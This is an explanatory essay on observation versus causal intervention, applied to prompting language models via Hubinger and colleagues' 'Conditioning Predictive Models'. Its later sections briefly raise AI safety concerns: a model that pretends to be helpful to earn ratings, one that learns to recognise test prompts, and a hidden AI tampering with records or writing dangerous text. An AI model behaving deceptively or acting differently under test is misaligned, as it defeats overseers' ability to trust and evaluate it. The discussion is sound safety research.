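# Prompting a predictive model as observation rather than causal intervention

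## What is the difference between observing something and bringing it about?

A language model is a program that engineers train on a large body of writing until it gives good probabilities for the next piece of any text. A prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue. A user who describes a situation in a prompt may want to know what to expect on learning that the situation holds, or what would happen if somebody brought it about. These two questions can have different answers. Seeing smoke over a wood is a good reason to expect a fire, but making smoke there with a machine does not start one.

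Theories of causation define this difference precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the mathematical study of causes to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the notation used below, and readers need only a little probability theory to follow it.

### A low barometer

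The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among just those cases in which X has the value x. To find it, divide the probability that both hold by the probability that X = x. Bayes' rule follows from doing that division both ways round. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Take a stretch of coast where the probability of a storm on any given day is 0.3. A barometer there reads low with probability 0.9 when a storm is on its way and with probability 0.1 when none is. Out of 1,000 days, then, 300 bring a storm, and the needle is low before 270 of them. The other 700 days are calm, and the needle is low on 70 of those. That makes 340 low readings, of which 270 come before a storm, so

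P(storm | low) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Updating on an observation in this way is called conditioning. The arithmetic doesn't involve causes, and the same figures work equally well for inferring readings from storms.

Now somebody opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle down to "low". The chance of a storm is still 0.3, because moving the needle does not affect the weather. But the probabilities given so far do not include that fact, so we have to add it.

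A causal graph is the usual way to show which variables cause which. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a cycle. In an old example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to Richard Jeffrey in 1969, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. One arrow runs from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm, with none between reading and storm. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes the reading and the storm evidence about each other although neither causes the other. If nobody records the pressure, it is also a latent variable, one that affects the data without appearing in them. For simplicity, suppose that a storm follows every fall in pressure and never comes without one. The probability of a fall is then 0.3,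 the same as the probability of a storm.

With the graph in hand, the probability of a whole state of affairs splits into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl wrote it as Set(X = x) in 1993 and later as do(X = x). On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into X, fixing X at x, and leaving everything else unchanged. Gutmann (2025) calls this "graph surgery" in lecture slides. In the formula, it means removing the factor for X. Pushing the needle removes P(reading | pressure), because the pressure no longer affects the needle's position. The remaining factors, P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure), give P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3. Such probabilities make up the interventional distribution.

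Observing a variable and setting it can have different implications even without a confounder. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) borrows the example of an espresso machine whose gauge tracks the pressure in the boiler. Jamming the gauge at zero does not affect the boiler, because the pressure causes the gauge reading and not the reverse.

The probabilities alone don't determine what causes what. Low needle and storm have a joint probability of 0.27, high needle and storm 0.03, low needle and calm 0.07, and high needle and calm 0.63. A world in which needles cause storms could produce exactly these four numbers, and in that world forcing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.79. No record of readings and storms, however long, would distinguish that world from ours. We have to learn the causal structure from how the instrument works, from further variables,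 or by moving the needle and seeing whether the chance of a storm changes.

A long-standing complaint is that "do" is vague. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality has no definite value because it depends on how people change their weight, for example by diet or exercise. Pearl, in *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, replies that "do" refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention and so does not depend on any choice of method. That seems right about what the symbol means inside a model. Whether any action a person could take matches that intervention is a separate question, which is easy to answer for a needle and much harder for body weight.

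### When seeing and doing agree

Often nobody can perform the intervention, and one would like to work out its result from observations. The obstacle is any path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such a path is called a back-door path, and reading ← pressure → storm is one. Let Z be a set of variables that contains no effect of X and that, once held fixed, blocks every back-door path. Then

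P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

This is the back-door adjustment formula. In the simplest graph, where Z causes both X and Y and X causes Y, it drops straight out of the surgery: strike the factor P(x | z), keep the other two, and sum over z. Ordinary conditioning can be written in almost the same way:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x).

The two answers differ only because of the last factor. Conditioning reweights the background causes to fit the observation, while an intervention leaves their weights unchanged. For the barometer, observing a low reading raises the probability of falling pressure from 0.3 to 0.79, but pushing the needle down by hand leaves it at 0.3.

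Seeing X = x and setting X to x therefore give the same result whenever X = x gives no information about Z. A randomised trial ensures this by design, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment and the patient's health doesn't affect the coin. The results also agree if one already knows Z and conditions on it along with X. If nobody has recorded the confounder, the formula can't be used. Other methods sometimes work, but in some cases no amount of data is enough to determine the effect.

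Medical risk calculators show how easily these conditions fail. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets. A model built on data from more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand puts her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11%. Changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers the prediction to 8%, but she should surely not stop taking them. The most likely explanation is that past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the tablets and also raised patients' risk.

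Adding variables does not always fix the problem, which is why the criterion excludes variables that X affects. A British model of covid-19 deaths gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because it also held respiratory disease fixed, which smoking causes. According to van Geloven and colleagues, French policy-makers nearly excluded smokers from protective measures because of this result.

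Using non-causal associations is not a defect in a predictive model. A forecaster who ignored the barometer because barometers do not cause storms would forecast worse. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general, arguing that a system not required to avoid such associations would waste useful information by ignoring them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case in which this went wrong, or nearly did, is a 1990s project on hospital admissions. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight predictive models from the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested them on 4,352 more. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers hoped to find patients at low enough risk for doctors to treat at home. But all the patients in the database had been in hospital, so the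 researchers had to assume, as they openly acknowledged, that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home.

The assumption was evidently false for people with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of the project's programs, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The paper attributes this to hospitals usually sending pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

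The asthma rule does not appear in the 1997 paper or in the earlier account of the rule-learning program, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), though both list asthma among their variables. The story therefore depends on the 2015 paper, which is a decent source because Caruana co-wrote the 1997 paper and a new model trained on the same group of patients learned the same pattern. The claim that asthmatics would have done much worse at home is based on medical knowledge, since a database of inpatients could not show it.

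What exactly was the mistake? Nobody proposed to give patients asthma or take it away. The thing the hospital would be setting was the treatment, T, and the models gave

P(death | asthma) = Σ_t P(death | asthma, T = t) × P(T = t | asthma),

with the last factor fixed by what doctors had done in the past. The decision called for P(death | asthma, do(T = home)). As an answer to the first question the low figure was correct, and a more accurate model would have reproduced it more faithfully. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and the team kept them away from patients because nobody could inspect them for other patterns of the kind. Caruana later told the medical journal NCMJ that every model trained on medical data picks up half a dozen things that are true of the data and wrong for the purpose.

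### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what seeing X = x tells us about Y. The second, intervention, concerns what happens to Y if we set X to x. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened had X been different, given what did happen. Answers at a lower level generally do not determine the answers at higher levels. In the barometer example, the three questions have different numerical answers, even though the needle stands at "high" in all of them.

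| Level | Question | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Association | An observer finds the needle at high. Will there be a storm? | 0.05 |
| Intervention | Somebody is about to fix the needle at high. Will there be a storm? | 0.30 |
| Counterfactual | The needle read low today. Had somebody fixed it at high, would a storm have come? | 0.79 |

The first figure comes from Bayes' rule again, 0.03 / 0.66. The second comes from the surgery described above. The third needs more than the do-operator. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh show why with a drinker who waited forty minutes at one bar and wonders how long the wait would have been at another. An expression that includes both the forty minutes and do(other bar) uses the same variable for the actual wait and the hypothetical one. The two waits need separate names and a model that connects them.

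A structural causal model does this. It gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Infer the background from what happened. The needle read low, so the pressure had fallen with probability 0.79.
2. Impose the change. Fix the needle at high and cut its tie to the pressure.
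3. Predict. A storm follows if the pressure fell, so its probability is 0.79.

A counterfactual first takes into account what one has learned about this particular day, whereas an intervention skips that step and uses the background conditions as they stand across all days.

Estimating what would have happened to a particular patient takes more assumptions than estimating a treatment's average effect. *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals* (van Amsterdam, 2021) gives the example of a randomised trial in which untreated patients score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and treated patients score 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. One treated patient scores 15, which is two standard deviations above the treated average, so the estimate of their score without treatment is 1.2, two standard deviations above the untreated average. An analyst who wrongly assumed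 a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups would get 6, despite having both averages right. Both analysts would still give the next patient the same advice about the average benefit. The figure of 1.2 also assumes that the patient would be the same number of standard deviations above average with or without treatment, which no trial can check, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

### Two conditionals about Oswald

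Philosophers of language came to much the same distinction through grammar. Ernest Adams drew attention in 1970 to pairs of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, now usually given in this form:

- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everybody accepts the indicative conditional "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy was shot. To accept the subjunctive or counterfactual conditional "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have", one has to believe in something like a second gunman waiting in reserve.

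Suppose a person puts the chance of a backup gunman at 2%. To judge the indicative, they use conditioning. They keep the fact that Kennedy was shot, add that Oswald did not do it, and revise their other beliefs to fit. The probability that someone else shot him is then 100%. To judge the subjunctive, they follow Pearl's three steps. They keep the background as the actual events suggest it was, including the 2% chance of a backup gunman, then remove Oswald's shot and run events forward. The probability that someone else would have shot Kennedy is then 2%. Structural models are one of several accounts of the subjunctive, and philosophers still argue over what both sentences mean, but they mostly agree on how to judge this pair.

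Grammar does not always show, however, whether a speaker means a condition as something learned or as something imposed. "If the barometer had read high, there would have been no storm" is subjunctive, yet many people would accept it by reasoning back from the barometer to the pressure, then forward to the weather. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading. David Lewis held that counterfactuals do not ordinarily work that way, but he allowed that a context can invite it. So it is fair to ask which kind of conditional a prompt is.

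## In what sense is a prompt an observation?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an indicative condition, meaning that the model updates on the prompt as if it had learned it. The paper's argument starts from what a language model learns to predict.

### What the camera records

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others, describes engineers who train a model to predict what a security camera will show as it watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the image can look unchanged, so even a perfect forecast of the image is not enough to determine where the diamond is.

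For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turned events into training data. People wrote things, some of the writing reached the internet, engineers scraped and filtered it, and software split it into tokens (words and pieces of words). To predict this record well, a model has to capture something about both the world and how it gets recorded. Prompting the model then amounts to conditioning on the camera having recorded a certain stretch of text.

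Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. A user can condition on a report that the diamond is in the vault, but not on the diamond being there. A prompt conditions the model on a fact only as far as the text makes that fact likely, and it can't do so at all for a fact that could never have left a trace in the training data.

They tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When given a title that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem (roughly, how to make AI systems do what people want), it wrote that no single solution exists. When the same title was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it produced a document presented as a full solution. The label made a different sort of document likely. Such a document might not contain a solution, because the user had specified only that it be presented as one.

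More text can narrow the gap. If every training document carried its web address and date, a user could condition on a document from a particular site and date. But these tags are also part of the recorded data, and somebody could have faked them or got them wrong.

### Treasure in Toronto

Between the prompt and the continuation the account places a step called back inference, which runs from the recorded text to the states of the world most likely to have produced it. Write s for a hidden state of the world. Then

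P(next text | prompt) = Σ_s P(next text | s, prompt) × P(s | prompt),

where Bayes' rule makes each weight P(s | prompt) proportional to P(s) × P(prompt | s). The last factor is the chance that the camera would have recorded this text if the world had been in state s.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure. If we learn that people will discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can be fairly sure that it was already in the ground yesterday. The discovery is excellent evidence that the treasure was there, even though it did not cause the treasure to be there.

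Some invented numbers show the sum at work. Let the prompt be a news story, dated tomorrow, about a road crew in Toronto that has dug up a chest of coins. There are two hidden states, treasure under the road and no treasure, and the chance of treasure before anyone reads the story is 1 in 10,000. If the treasure is there, the camera records such a story half the time. If it is not, the camera still records one with probability 1 in 100,000, as a hoax or a piece of fiction. So

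P(treasure | story) ≈ 0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.83.

Suppose the text goes on to give the result of a metal-detector survey from last week. A survey finds metal with probability 0.9 over treasure and 0.1 elsewhere, which gives

P(metal | story) ≈ 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77,

compared with 0.10 for a stretch of road with no story about it. The 0.17 is what separates an observation conditional from a condition on the facts. The user may have meant to suppose that the crew really found treasure, but the prompt supposes only that a story reports it, and so the hoaxes stay in the sum. And if a prankster had slipped the story into the paper regardless of what lay under the road, the chance of metal would have stayed at 0.10.

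The treasure corresponds to air pressure in the barometer example, the story to the needle, and the survey to the storm. In text, though, the prompt can also influence the continuation directly, in addition to sharing causes with it, because writers read what they have just written. This is why the prompt appears in the first factor of the sum too.

Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that s would include only the author of a text when the model is capable, though a common view is that a language model needs to represent nothing more. Their reason is that what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect a model to represent the author's surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly. The date is also a hidden variable, because training texts are not in chronological order.

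They describe prompting as sampling from a "counterfactual world" in which the text made it into the training set. The word "counterfactual" can mislead here. Prompting belongs on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, association, because nothing in the sum cuts the story off from its usual causes. They also offer back inference as a way of thinking about predictors. The sum specifies what good predictions should equal, but a network could make those predictions without storing a list of hidden states.

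### The user's view and the model's

Still, somebody types the prompt, and typing is an action. Doesn't that make it an intervention?

Writing a prompt does intervene on the machine running the model. But the model treats the prompt as an observation, like a forecaster who works in a windowless room and learns the barometer reading by telephone. If the caller reports "low", the forecaster gives a storm a probability of 0.79; if the caller reports "high", the probability is 0.05. The caller can lie, and so has complete control over the forecast but no effect on the weather. Each forecast is still a conditional probability, calculated as if the reading had come from a barometer in the ordinary way.

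A language model is in the forecaster's position. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, draws the causal graph of the machine and puts the prompt at its root, with no arrows leading into it. An intervention on the prompt therefore has nothing to cut, and observing a prompt gives the same probabilities for the output as setting it. Beckers calls this a collapse of the causal hierarchy, and warns that the levels still differ in meaning even where their numbers agree. In the training data, on the other hand, the opening of a text is no root. It has an author, a purpose and a subject, and the rest of the text shares them. Training fits the machine to those data, so for a well-trained model

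P_machine(output | do(prompt)) = P_machine(output | prompt) ≈ P_data(next text | prompt).

The first equality holds because of the model's structure, and the approximation holds because of the model's training. Neither gives P_world(outcome | do(event)), the quantity a user with a causal question wants.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of causality that people confuse here. Within-model causality concerns the mechanisms that operate inside the network. Behind-data causality concerns the processes that produced the data, as far as the network represents them. A typed prompt is a cause in the within-model sense, and the network processes it according to what it has learned about the causes behind the data.

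The mismatch is easy to see when a prompt looks like nothing in the training set. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie et al. (2021) discuss a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a person's name to their nationality and then their occupation, not to another person. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, still gave "Polish" the highest probability. Xie et al. prove that, for an idealised model, inference from the prompt to the kind of document it came from settles on the right kind as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the kind of document than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The user wrote the prompt for a purpose that no biographer had, but the model's probabilities are still those for texts that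 arose in the ordinary way.

Hubinger and colleagues rely on this gap when they discuss tags. They argue that a user may safely prompt with a false web address as long as no false addresses appeared in training, since the model should ideally have learned only about the camera that collected its training data and nothing about the people who would later test it. A prompt given to a model in use belongs to no training set, so the relevant question is what text would have followed if the prompt had been training data. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model generalises this way, and a model that had learned to recognise test prompts would be conditioning on something else.

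### Changing a word and running the model again

Researchers do talk about intervening on a model's text, and even about its counterfactual outputs. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) start from how a model writes each token, with a network computing a probability for every token and a sampler picking one at random. Suppose a model has answered that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. The counterfactual question is what the rest of the answer would have been if the model had picked purple.

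Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model carry on is an intervention, and the new ending may have nothing in common with the old one. In their illustration it thanks the user for asking. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense also has to keep the luck of the original draw, and then the answer continues with the colour of lavender. To hold the luck fixed, Chatzi and colleagues use a standard trick for random sampling. The sampler draws a noise value u_t for each token t from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the token with the largest value of

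log P(t | text so far) + u_t.

Each token is then chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. Because all the randomness comes from the noise, reusing the same noise after changing a word shows what effect that word had. In a test with 2,000 questions and two small open models, where one token was changed at a time, the endings with reused noise stayed closer to the originals than endings with fresh noise.

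In a further test, the models made up people for a census, listing each person's age, sex, citizenship, race and other attributes, ending with occupation, income and education. The researchers changed a person's sex and regenerated the entries that followed. With one of the models, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, although the median incomes of the men and women it had made up were identical. This is useful information about the model, but only entries later in the list can be affected by a change. Education comes after income, so giving someone a doctorate could never raise their income, while changing their income could remove their doctorate.

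An intervention on a model's input affects the words that come after it, whatever the causal order of the things those words describe. If a user changes "the barometer read low" to "the barometer read high", the edit is a clean intervention on the model, but the continuation will still lean towards fine weather because high readings and fine weather go together in the training data. Chatzi and colleagues caution that their counterfactuals may not match people's shared causal understanding of the world.

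Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently developed much the same method. They infer from a finished text the noise that could have produced it, and they intervene on the network's internal numbers as well as its words. In one test, they used a version of GPT2-XL edited to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and regenerated 75 sentences that had mentioned the Louvre and Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions put the museum in Rome, and the rest still had it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, one sentence originally said that a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, and its new version credited a Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes come from either side effects of the edit or the model's associations between places and the words that tend to accompany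 them. Whatever the cause, the intervention changed GPT2-XL and did not produce a description of a world that differs from ours only in the Louvre's location.

Beckers objects to the Gumbel method on other grounds. Many noise schemes give a model the same output probabilities but different counterfactuals. Even with two possible prompts and two possible outputs, the counterfactual probability can be 0 under one scheme and 1 under another. The Gumbel scheme is one of these, and it has its own bias. In an example that Beckers takes from earlier work, a model would give two outputs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on a new prompt, but the Gumbel calculation changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing observed on the old prompt favours either output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a related effect, that the method always raises the probability of the token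 that actually appeared.

Beckers's alternative is very simple. To find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt, give it that prompt:

P(output would have been y* | prompt was x, output was y, prompt had been x*) = P(y* | x*).

That seems right for users who want to know what a different prompt would have produced, because they can learn nothing useful about one run from the random draws in another.

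Beckers accepts that a tendency to stay close to the original text suits some purposes, and the disagreement is in any case about the sampler. Both methods use, without changing them, the conditional probabilities that the network learned from text.

### Do transformers infer hidden causes?

Evidence that networks do something like back inference comes mostly from small, synthetic datasets, where researchers set the hidden causes and so know what they are. Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, drawing one of five hidden "concepts" for each document. Each concept was a set of rules about which tokens tend to follow which. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on these documents and prompted them with strings of short examples that shared a concept.

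Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a four-layer transformer got 60% right and a sixteen-layer one 85%. Networks trained on a single concept, or on random sequences, did not learn from the examples in a prompt, and neither did networks prompted with concepts absent from their training. These failures are more informative than the gains in accuracy, because they are what one would expect if the prompt selects among hidden causes that the network already represents. But Xie and colleagues measured only outputs, and a network might reach the same accuracy in another way.

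Mohammadpour and Franke examined the internals of 45 small transformers, each with 4,051 parameters. They trained the transformers on triplets of tokens, with each triplet representing a cause and two effects. The cause was either plus or minus, each effect matched it with probability p, and the three tokens appeared in random order. There were three families of triplets, which had no tokens in common and used p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one family, the transformer never had to predict the cause after seeing both effects during training. Each family was held out in this way for fifteen of the transformers.

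With p = 0.8, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a plus cause at 0.8 after one plus effect, 0.94 after two, and 0.5 if the effects disagree. The networks came close to these values in the families they had trained on. They did worse in the held-out family, though still far better than chance. There, they responded correctly to a single effect but gave too little weight to a second one that agreed with it.

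After the network combines the tokens, one direction in its internal activity records whether the evidence points to plus, minus or neither. A later rescaling step sets the strength of that evidence. When a second effect appears, the activity shrinks and the rescaling then magnifies the evidence. In the held-out family the activity shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the rescaling magnified the evidence less, which explains the shortfall.

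Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether this direction worked as a belief about the cause by shifting the activity along it. Predictions for the cause and the unseen effect moved together, much as Bayes' rule requires. At p = 0.8, for instance, a probability of 0.8 for the cause should go with 0.68 for the effect.

This is good evidence that prediction training can produce back inference, and that it can carry over to a combination absent from the training data. It is weaker evidence about large models, to which Mohammadpour and Franke say the results do not transfer directly. The cause also appeared as a token in training, whereas texts seldom state why somebody wrote them. The networks could not have learned that it was a cause, because a chain running from one effect through the "cause" to the other would produce the same probabilities.

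*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same sum over hidden concepts to describe how prompts and direct changes to internal activity affect the outputs of larger language models. The sum is a starting assumption of its model of behaviour, so the paper is less of a test of whether the sum is accurate.

### Is a fine-tuned assistant still a predictor?

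Most people use assistants that have been fine-tuned, or trained further after learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One objection to treating a prompt as an observation is that such a model produces what earns reward instead of predicting what a camera would record.

A reply comes from Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If π₀ is the original model, π the new one, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises

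J(π) = E_π[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Now define a target distribution by reweighting the original model, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r and substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*. The target has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

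Suppose the original model gives a thorough answer 10% of the time and a curt one 90%, and raters approve of them with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Let the reward be the logarithm of the approval probability, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend, and set β to 1. The tuned model then gives the thorough answer with probability 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31, which equals the original model's probability of a thorough answer given that a rater approved. Halving β raises this to 0.64, the probability given that two raters independently approved.

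Later work has repeated the result with little change. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this kind of fine-tuning "essentially a Bayesian inference problem", and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for whole sequences of steps by an AI agent. The mathematics is sound, but it describes the best possible result of training, which actual training may not reach.

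Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that fine-tuned models remain conditioned predictors "plausible, but uncertain". They worry that training on helpfulness might first lead a model to predict a helpful agent and then remove everything except the agent's own goal-seeking machinery. They also point to mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model settles on one highly rated kind of answer and neglects equally good ones that the target distribution would include.

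Even if the reply is correct, approval is also an observation with several possible causes. High ratings are consistent with both a helpful AI and one that is pretending to be helpful. The reweighting also doesn't turn a prompt into an intervention, because for a given prompt, π₀ is still the original model's conditional distribution, including its back inference, and the reward only multiplies it.

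## Why does a counterfactual prompt lead to inferences nobody asked for?

A prompt that describes an event is evidence about what would have caused the event, and about who would write such a text and why. A good predictor uses both kinds of evidence, and either can lead to a continuation the user did not intend. The problem is worst with a counterfactual prompt, which describes a situation that is unlikely to have occurred, given the predictor's other evidence. Few ordinary explanations fit such a prompt, so the predictor assigns most of the probability to strange ones.

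### An earthquake in the Bay Area

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model prompted with the statement that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that Hubinger wanted to go home to family. That would be a fair guess about a stranger, but it is wrong here because Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area. A model with detailed information about Hubinger might instead infer that there was an earthquake, because that information makes the usual motives for moving unlikely, and even a very capable model can't rule out an earthquake in advance.

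Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious earthquake in a given year is 0.002 and that half of all residents would leave after one. The chance that a resident leaves because of an earthquake is then 0.001. If a typical resident has a 0.05 chance of leaving for ordinary reasons, learning that one has left raises the chance of an earthquake to about 0.001 / 0.051, or 2%. But if the model assigns Hubinger only a 0.001 chance of leaving for ordinary reasons, learning that Hubinger has left raises it to about 0.001 / 0.002, or 50%. A user who wanted to read about Hubinger's new life in another city would then get the aftermath of an earthquake about half the time.

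The model's beliefs about earthquakes are the same in both cases, but the amount of information it has about the person differs. A better predictor can therefore make the unwanted inference more dramatic.

### What happened to the chip factories?

Hubinger and colleagues consider counterfactual prompts because they would like to use a predictor to write AI safety research, but worry that it might attribute very good research to a powerful AI, whose writing could be dangerous to read. One remedy they consider is to condition on an event that would have slowed AI development, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a jump in the price of computing, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. The event has to be reasonably likely according to the predictor.

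Here is an invented example of what could go wrong. War has a probability of 0.02 and a great earthquake 0.01, and the two never happen together. Each destroys the world's chip factories half the time, and nothing else destroys them. Safety research continues with probability 0.2 after a war and 0.8 otherwise. The user prompts the model with the loss of the factories and asks about the research. Conditioning gives

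P(lost) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015,

P(war | lost) = 0.01 / 0.015 ≈ 0.67,

P(research continues | lost) ≈ 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40.

If somebody imposed the loss from outside, war would keep its original probability:

P(research continues | do(lost)) = 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79.

In this example the factories have no effect on the research. The model would also have given 0.79 if nobody had mentioned them. The whole drop to 0.40 comes from the war, which the user never brought up and to which the model now assigns a probability of two-thirds.

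0.40 is the right answer for somebody who has just heard that the factories are gone. The user wanted to imagine the world without the factories but otherwise unchanged, but the prompt did not express that.

The user could raise the answer to 0.80 by adding that an earthquake destroyed the factories. This works because the example has only two possible causes and the user knows both. In practice, the list of possible causes is open-ended, and their probabilities come from the model's beliefs, which the user can't see. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor might have a better theory of international politics than its users, and might assign a major war an extremely low probability. If the model put the chance of war at 0.001 instead of 0.02, the original prompt would give 0.75 instead of 0.40.

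### Who would write this?

Back inference also applies to a text's origin. In the treasure example, the story had a 0.17 probability of being a hoax or fiction. Suppose treasure were a thousand times rarer, with a chance of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other numbers stayed the same. The chance of a story about a real find would fall to 0.00000005, while the chance of an invented story would still be 0.00001. The probability that the story is made up would then be above 0.99, because a rarer event leads to fewer true reports but is just as easy to make up stories about.

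Bayes' rule gives the general form as a ratio:

P(invented | text) / P(genuine | text) = [P(invented) / P(genuine)] × [P(text | invented) / P(text | genuine)].

A counterfactual prompt makes P(text | genuine) very small. Unless invented texts of that kind are just as rare, the ratio becomes large.

Hubinger and colleagues give the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" as an example. A user might type it hoping to get such a textbook, but it would also make a good title for an April Fools' post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI safety. Another of their examples is a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, which a model might treat as a scene from an animated film. The hardest case is a prompt that contradicts the historical record in the training data, such as one describing a nuclear war in 2020 when the data include two more years of writing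 without one. The model might continue the text as if the war had happened, as the user hopes. It might also treat the text as fiction, or as evidence that a hidden AI has tampered with the record.

More evidence in the prompt can make a joke a less likely explanation for the textbook. The user could add that it was still online several days later, that it did not appear on 1 April, that other sites carried detailed analyses of it, and that researchers had signed endorsements with cryptographic keys. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect confusion with fiction to be a minor problem in the long run. That is plausible for a textbook that might exist. But if the prompt describes a war that contradicts the model's training data, added detail may only make the fiction seem more elaborate.

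Hubinger and colleagues looked for this kind of inference by asking a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when the text held no obvious clue to the year. But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic gains in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers concluded that they "weakly" believed the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had planned to include an example of a future date in a prompt improving the answer, but dropped it when they were no longer sure the effect was real. This evidence was thin even in early 2023, and the model is now many generations old.

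#### Text written for a model

An improbable text may also be a prompt that somebody wrote to get a prediction from a model. Training data contain many prompts, along with the outputs they produced. If the input is strange enough, "somebody is asking a model to imagine this" becomes a better explanation than "this happened". The most likely continuation may then be more of the prompt, so the model might add further instructions to the user's request and never answer it.

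Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways to prevent this. One is to make inputs that the model can't distinguish from genuine records, for instance by having a second model filter out those that look artificial. They doubt this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to make. For example, a text from the future might contain the prime factors of a very large number. A model could verify the factors by multiplying them, but a user who didn't know them couldn't put them in the prompt.

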